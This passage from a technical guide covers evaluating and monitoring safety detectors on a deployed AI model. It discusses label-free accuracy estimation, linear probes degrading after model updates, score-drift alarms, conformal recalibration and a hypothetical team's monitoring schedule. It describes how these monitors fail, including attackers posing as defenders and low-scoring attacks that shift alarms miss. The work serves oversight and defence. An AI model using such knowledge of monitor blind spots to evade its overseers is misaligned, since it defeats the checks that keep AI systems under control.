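Suppose 500 of the assistant's unflagged conversations ask for a port scanner for "my company's network". If all 500 users are defenders, the detector catches 80 of 110 attacks and its TPR is 73%. If 400 of them are attackers posing as defenders, it catches 80 of 510 and its TPR is 16%. The texts are identical in both cases, so the scores, confidence values and agreement between detectors are too. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 28 points in at least one of them.

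More unlabelled data can't solve this problem, because it only improves the estimate of p(x), and the two cases differ in p(y | x). Any method that uses no deployment labels has to rely on an assumption to distinguish them. Importance weighting assumes that p(y | x) is the same as in the labelled data, and label-shift correction assumes the same of p(x | y). Tests on past shifts show where an assumption has held before, but an attacker can deliberately break it. People who read only the text may not be able to tell the two cases apart either.

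The hypothetical team labels flagged conversations to measure precision and uses the flag rate to bound the FPR. It searches the unflagged traffic with a second detector and reports how many missed attacks it found. It doesn't report a TPR on real attacks, because its labels can't distinguish a TPR of 73% from one of 1%.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Best use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
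| Random audit | Random deployment labels | Correct labels | FPR | Finds almost no rare attacks |
| Sampling by score | Labels from each score group | Random choice within groups | Precision, and TPR when harm is fairly common | One miss in the largest group changes everything |
| Active testing | Labels chosen with known probabilities | Every possible error can be selected | Overall error with a small budget | The surrogate has the detector's blind spots |
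| Importance weighting | Labelled test data and unlabelled traffic | Same p(y \| x), and no kind of input missing from the test data | FPR after a change in length, language or topic | A few examples carry most of the weight |
| Label-shift correction | TPR, FPR and the flag rate | Same p(x \| y) | Prevalence of common labels | Small FPR errors swamp a low prevalence |
| Prediction-powered inference | A judge's labels on everything and human labels on a random part | Both cover the same traffic | Precision and other common shares | The judge makes more errors than there are attacks |
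| Detector's confidence | Unlabelled traffic | Confidence still matches accuracy | Choosing what to label | Confident misses |
| Agreement between models | Several detectors and unlabelled traffic | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Rough overall accuracy | Detectors make the same mistakes |

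## Checking after launch that the evaluation still holds

The hypothetical team's results describe one detector, one version of the assistant and a few weeks of traffic. Four kinds of change can put them out of date:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New users or features | The mix of harmless traffic, and so the threshold and FPR | The deployment description, block rates for each type of conversation, and the old attacks in any new format |
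| New attacks | The TPR | Fresh attacks at the current threshold |
| A changed policy | The labels | Relabelling of the affected examples; the scores stay the same |
| An update of the watched model | Every score from a probe | All test sets and the threshold; the labels on users' requests stay the same |

Suppose the company bans requests for working exploits of published software flaws. The team finds 40 such requests among its hard negatives, and its records show that the system blocked three of them. Allowing the other 37 was correct under the old policy but now counts as a miss. The system therefore catches 7.5% of the newly banned requests, compared with 86% of the experts' attacks. The team learns this without running the system again.

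### Probes after a model update

Duan tested unchanged probes on updated models and found that fine-tuning often made the probes perform worse, while quantization rarely did. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?".

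For harmful requests, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.024, but the median loss of TPR at an FPR of 1% was 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to only one or two false positives.

Heavier training can harm a probe less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from two other benchmarks.

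In the successor models, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had nevertheless rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe can tolerate this because its score depends only on how far the activations lie along its own weight vector. After a 30° rotation, about 87% (cos 30°) of the distance between safe and unsafe prompts still lies along the old direction.

The two studies agree more than they first appear to, because Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, the dataset whose probes also held up best in Duan's tests. A team whose probe detects something else can't assume it will be as stable. Duan recommends revalidating by default after any fine-tuning. If the probe then needs repair, this may be possible without labels. Realigning the updated model's activations, which takes none, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair in his targeted test.

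### Does random noise resemble an update?

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of news-site comments. Each embedding was the vector that a language model computes at the last token, scaled to a length of 1. They left the language model unchanged, added random noise to the test embeddings, and ran the same classifier on them.

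The noise lowered the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but lowered its average confidence by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the wrong verdicts came with high confidence. The noise moves many scores across the decision boundary without clustering them near it, where confidence is low. A company that watched only the average confidence could easily miss this failure.

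The paper describes the noise as a drift of about 1°, but its formula implies much more. It adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about

0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.60

Noise of length 0.60 that is nearly perpendicular to an embedding of length 1 rotates the embedding by arctan(0.60) ≈ 31°. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was 0.79 to 0.96, an angle of 16° to 38°. These real updates rotated the activations about as much as the noise rotated the embedding, yet AUROC hardly changed. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different models and layers.

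The difference probably arises because the noise is drawn separately for each text and scrambles the order of the scores. An update changes one set of weights for all texts, so the scores of similar texts tend to shift together. Probes that Duan retrained on updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still in those models.

The paper also found that AUROC collapsed when the researchers added the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain because, apart from a small effect of rescaling, it should add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

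Sahoo and colleagues warn in an appendix that their noise may not reflect real updates, and they say the size of real drift is unknown. They still conclude that companies must retrain their classifiers with every update. Their experiment does give a good reason to retest with labelled data, since a classifier's confidence may not reveal a failure. But we can't learn from it how often real updates cause failures.

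### An alarm on the detector's scores

Between updates, a team can watch for changes in traffic by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

1. Store the first w scores as a fixed reference, where w is 100 or 200.
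2. Keep a sliding window of the latest w scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible score s, find the share of reference scores and the share of window scores at or below s. The largest difference between the two shares is the KS statistic, D.
4. Run the same procedure on 50 streams of ordinary prompts, note the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.
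5. Raise an alarm when D passes the threshold.

If 90 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 55 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.35. One of Leong's thresholds was 0.29, so this would raise an alarm.

Leong ran 800 tests, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each test used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. The monitor succeeded if its first alarm came after the shift began and it raised no alarm on a parallel stream with no shift. It succeeded in 86.8% of the tests. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the shift or on the parallel stream.

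Leong stresses that these results show the monitor detecting a constructed change in a classifier's scores, not a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm too. In one of the five collections, the test software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so two thirds of them contained only harmless text. The monitor still succeeded in 143 of the 160 tests with that collection.

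The change also has to be large. Suppose a share ε of the traffic is new, with a score distribution G, and the rest still follows the reference distribution F. The difference between the new mixture and the reference is then

|(1 − ε)·F + ε·G − F| = ε·|G − F| ≤ ε

The KS statistic D can't exceed the share of traffic that is new, apart from chance variation. In Leong's simulations, the KS monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only when about 20% of prompts had shifted. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same rate when 4% had shifted, but it took about 930 prompts to detect the change.

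If attacks on the invented assistant rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 a day, D would rise by at most 0.0009. Counting blocks would be a much better way to detect the increase, because a system that catches 86% of the extra 900 attacks would block about 1,060 conversations a day instead of 290.

Neither method detects attacks that get low scores. Leong tested 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, and the monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two detectors is more promising. In a set of 49 attacks that the same classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard's score differed enough from the classifier's to raise an alarm on 37.

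Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The invented team should therefore set its alarm threshold using several weeks of its own traffic, including weekends.

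### Adjusting the threshold after an alarm

Leong also tried to correct the classifier's decisions after an alarm without collecting new labels. The method, conformal prediction, gives each text a set of plausible labels instead of a single one.

It starts with labelled calibration examples and computes for each one

α = 1 − (the probability that the classifier gives to the true label)

With 300 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off q is the 271st smallest α. For a new text, the set contains every label whose α is at most q. If the set contains one label, the system uses it. If it contains both labels or neither, the system abstains, and a company could send the text to a person. The true label will be in the set at least 90% of the time, provided the new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

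After a shift, this guarantee no longer holds. The usual remedy is to give each calibration example a density-ratio weight, as in importance weighting, and recompute q. Leong estimated these weights by training a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

The reweighting step failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, and Leong had only a few hundred examples, so the simple classifier could separate old data from new perfectly. It classified every calibration example as clearly old, and all of them got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the adjustment left the cut-off almost unchanged and produced no warning. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but here was a sign that the reweighting had failed.

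A control test on one of the three supports this explanation. Leong randomly split harmless examples from a single source into "old" and "new". The simple classifier had memorised its training examples, since it was right on 94% of them but had an AUROC of only 0.53 on examples it had not trained on.

Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions along which they varied most. On jailbreaks, coverage (the share of texts whose set contains the true label) rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

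Higher coverage may only mean that the system abstains more often. Suppose a classifier gives a jailbreak a 25% probability of being harmful. With a cut-off of 0.3, the set contains only "harmless", and the attack gets through. With a cut-off of 0.8, the set contains both labels, so the attack counts as covered even though the system has abstained. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained this way. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, so more than the inputs had changed, and the weighting method doesn't allow for that.

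For rare attacks, even a valid guarantee would offer little protection, because a system that put only "harmless" in every set would easily meet it.

### Testing for a fall in accuracy without labels

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, address the question that a score alarm leaves open, which is whether a classifier has become less accurate on new data. Their method works as follows:

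1. Take labelled data from the original distribution and divide them into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a logistic regression to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts is right. Its inputs are 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and how evenly it spreads probability over the labels.
3. Apply this predictor to the second part and to the unlabelled user data. Its average prediction is an estimate of accuracy on each.
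4. Test whether the estimate for user data is lower by more than an allowed margin m.

The last step borrows the non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. It starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than m, and the data have to disprove this. The test statistic is

t = (A_user − A_test + m) / √( s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test )

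where A is the estimated accuracy, s the standard deviation of the predictions and n the number of examples. If t is above about 1.65, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

Suppose the estimates are 95.0% on 1,000 test examples and 94.2% on 5,000 user examples, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both and a margin of 2 points. Then t is 2.3, and the classifier passes. With only 200 user examples, t would be 1.0 and the result inconclusive. A lack of data therefore never counts as evidence that the evaluation still holds, whereas an ordinary test is least likely to detect a difference when the sample is small.

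In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin set to zero, the filter never passed a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. The experiments reused three trained models and the same groups of images, so they are far from independent. On toxic comments, 93.3% of the filter's decisions were correct, but those comments came from the original distribution.

Like other methods without labels, this one rests on an assumption, here that the predictor's probabilities are as accurate on user data as on the original data. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of user data from time to time and correcting the margin:

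m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

where Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. In the example above, if a labelled sample showed a true accuracy of 91.2% on user data, Δ_user would be 3 points. With no error on the test data, m′ would be −1 point, so the estimate for user data would have to be at least 1 point *higher* than the estimate for test data. The classifier would then fail, as it should. The satellite-image experiments didn't use this correction.

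The method also assumes covariate shift and users who aren't trying to deceive it, and it tests only overall accuracy. It may suit a detector of common problems such as rude comments, but it is of little use to the hypothetical team because missed attacks barely change the system's overall accuracy.

### A routine for the invented team

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how often to check or by what method. For NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They explain why tests before release aren't enough, but list the detection of drift as a challenge and the best frequency of monitoring as an open question. They also record practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. The team therefore sets its own schedule, which takes about eight hours of reading a week:

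- **Every day**, it counts flags and blocks, separately for long conversations, new features and defensive-security users. Chance alone moves a count of 290 blocks by about 33 in either direction.
- **Every week**, it reads 100 random conversations. They will almost certainly contain no attacks, but the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any type that makes up 3% of traffic, so it can keep its deployment description current.
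- **Every week**, it also reads 100 randomly chosen blocked conversations to estimate precision, and the 50 allowed conversations that its guard model finds most suspicious in a sample of traffic.
- **Every three months**, experts who haven't worked on the test before write 20 attacks, each from its own template.

If 30 of the 100 blocked conversations are attacks, the interval for precision is 22% to 40%. Pooling four such weeks would narrow it to 26% to 35%. If precision then falls to 15% while the system still blocks 290 conversations a day, the system is catching about 44 attacks a day instead of 87. Either fewer people are attacking or more attacks are getting through, and the blocked conversations can't show which.

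The 20 fresh attacks can help show whether the TPR has fallen. The system has about a 5% chance of missing six or more of them if its TPR on such attacks is still 86%, and about an 87% chance if the TPR has fallen to 60%. The original 86% was uncertain, so six misses are a reason to investigate rather than proof of a decline.

The team writes down in advance what will trigger a full re-evaluation:

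- fine-tuning or replacement of the assistant's model, or any change to the prompted classifier;
- a feature that lets attackers submit a new kind of input, however few ordinary users adopt it;
- a new group of users that makes up more than 1% of traffic;
- six or more misses among the 20 fresh attacks;
- a real attack that the system missed and that works again when the team rewords it;
- a block rate that stays above 0.04% or below 0.02% for a week without a known cause.

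A policy change triggers relabelling first, and a full re-evaluation only if the detector does badly on the new labels.

Before switching to the model update due in two months, the team runs the new model on the stored test sets and on a day's traffic in shadow deployment. It resets the probe's threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of conversations, then compares the old and new versions on each attack. The old version stays in service until the new one has passed.
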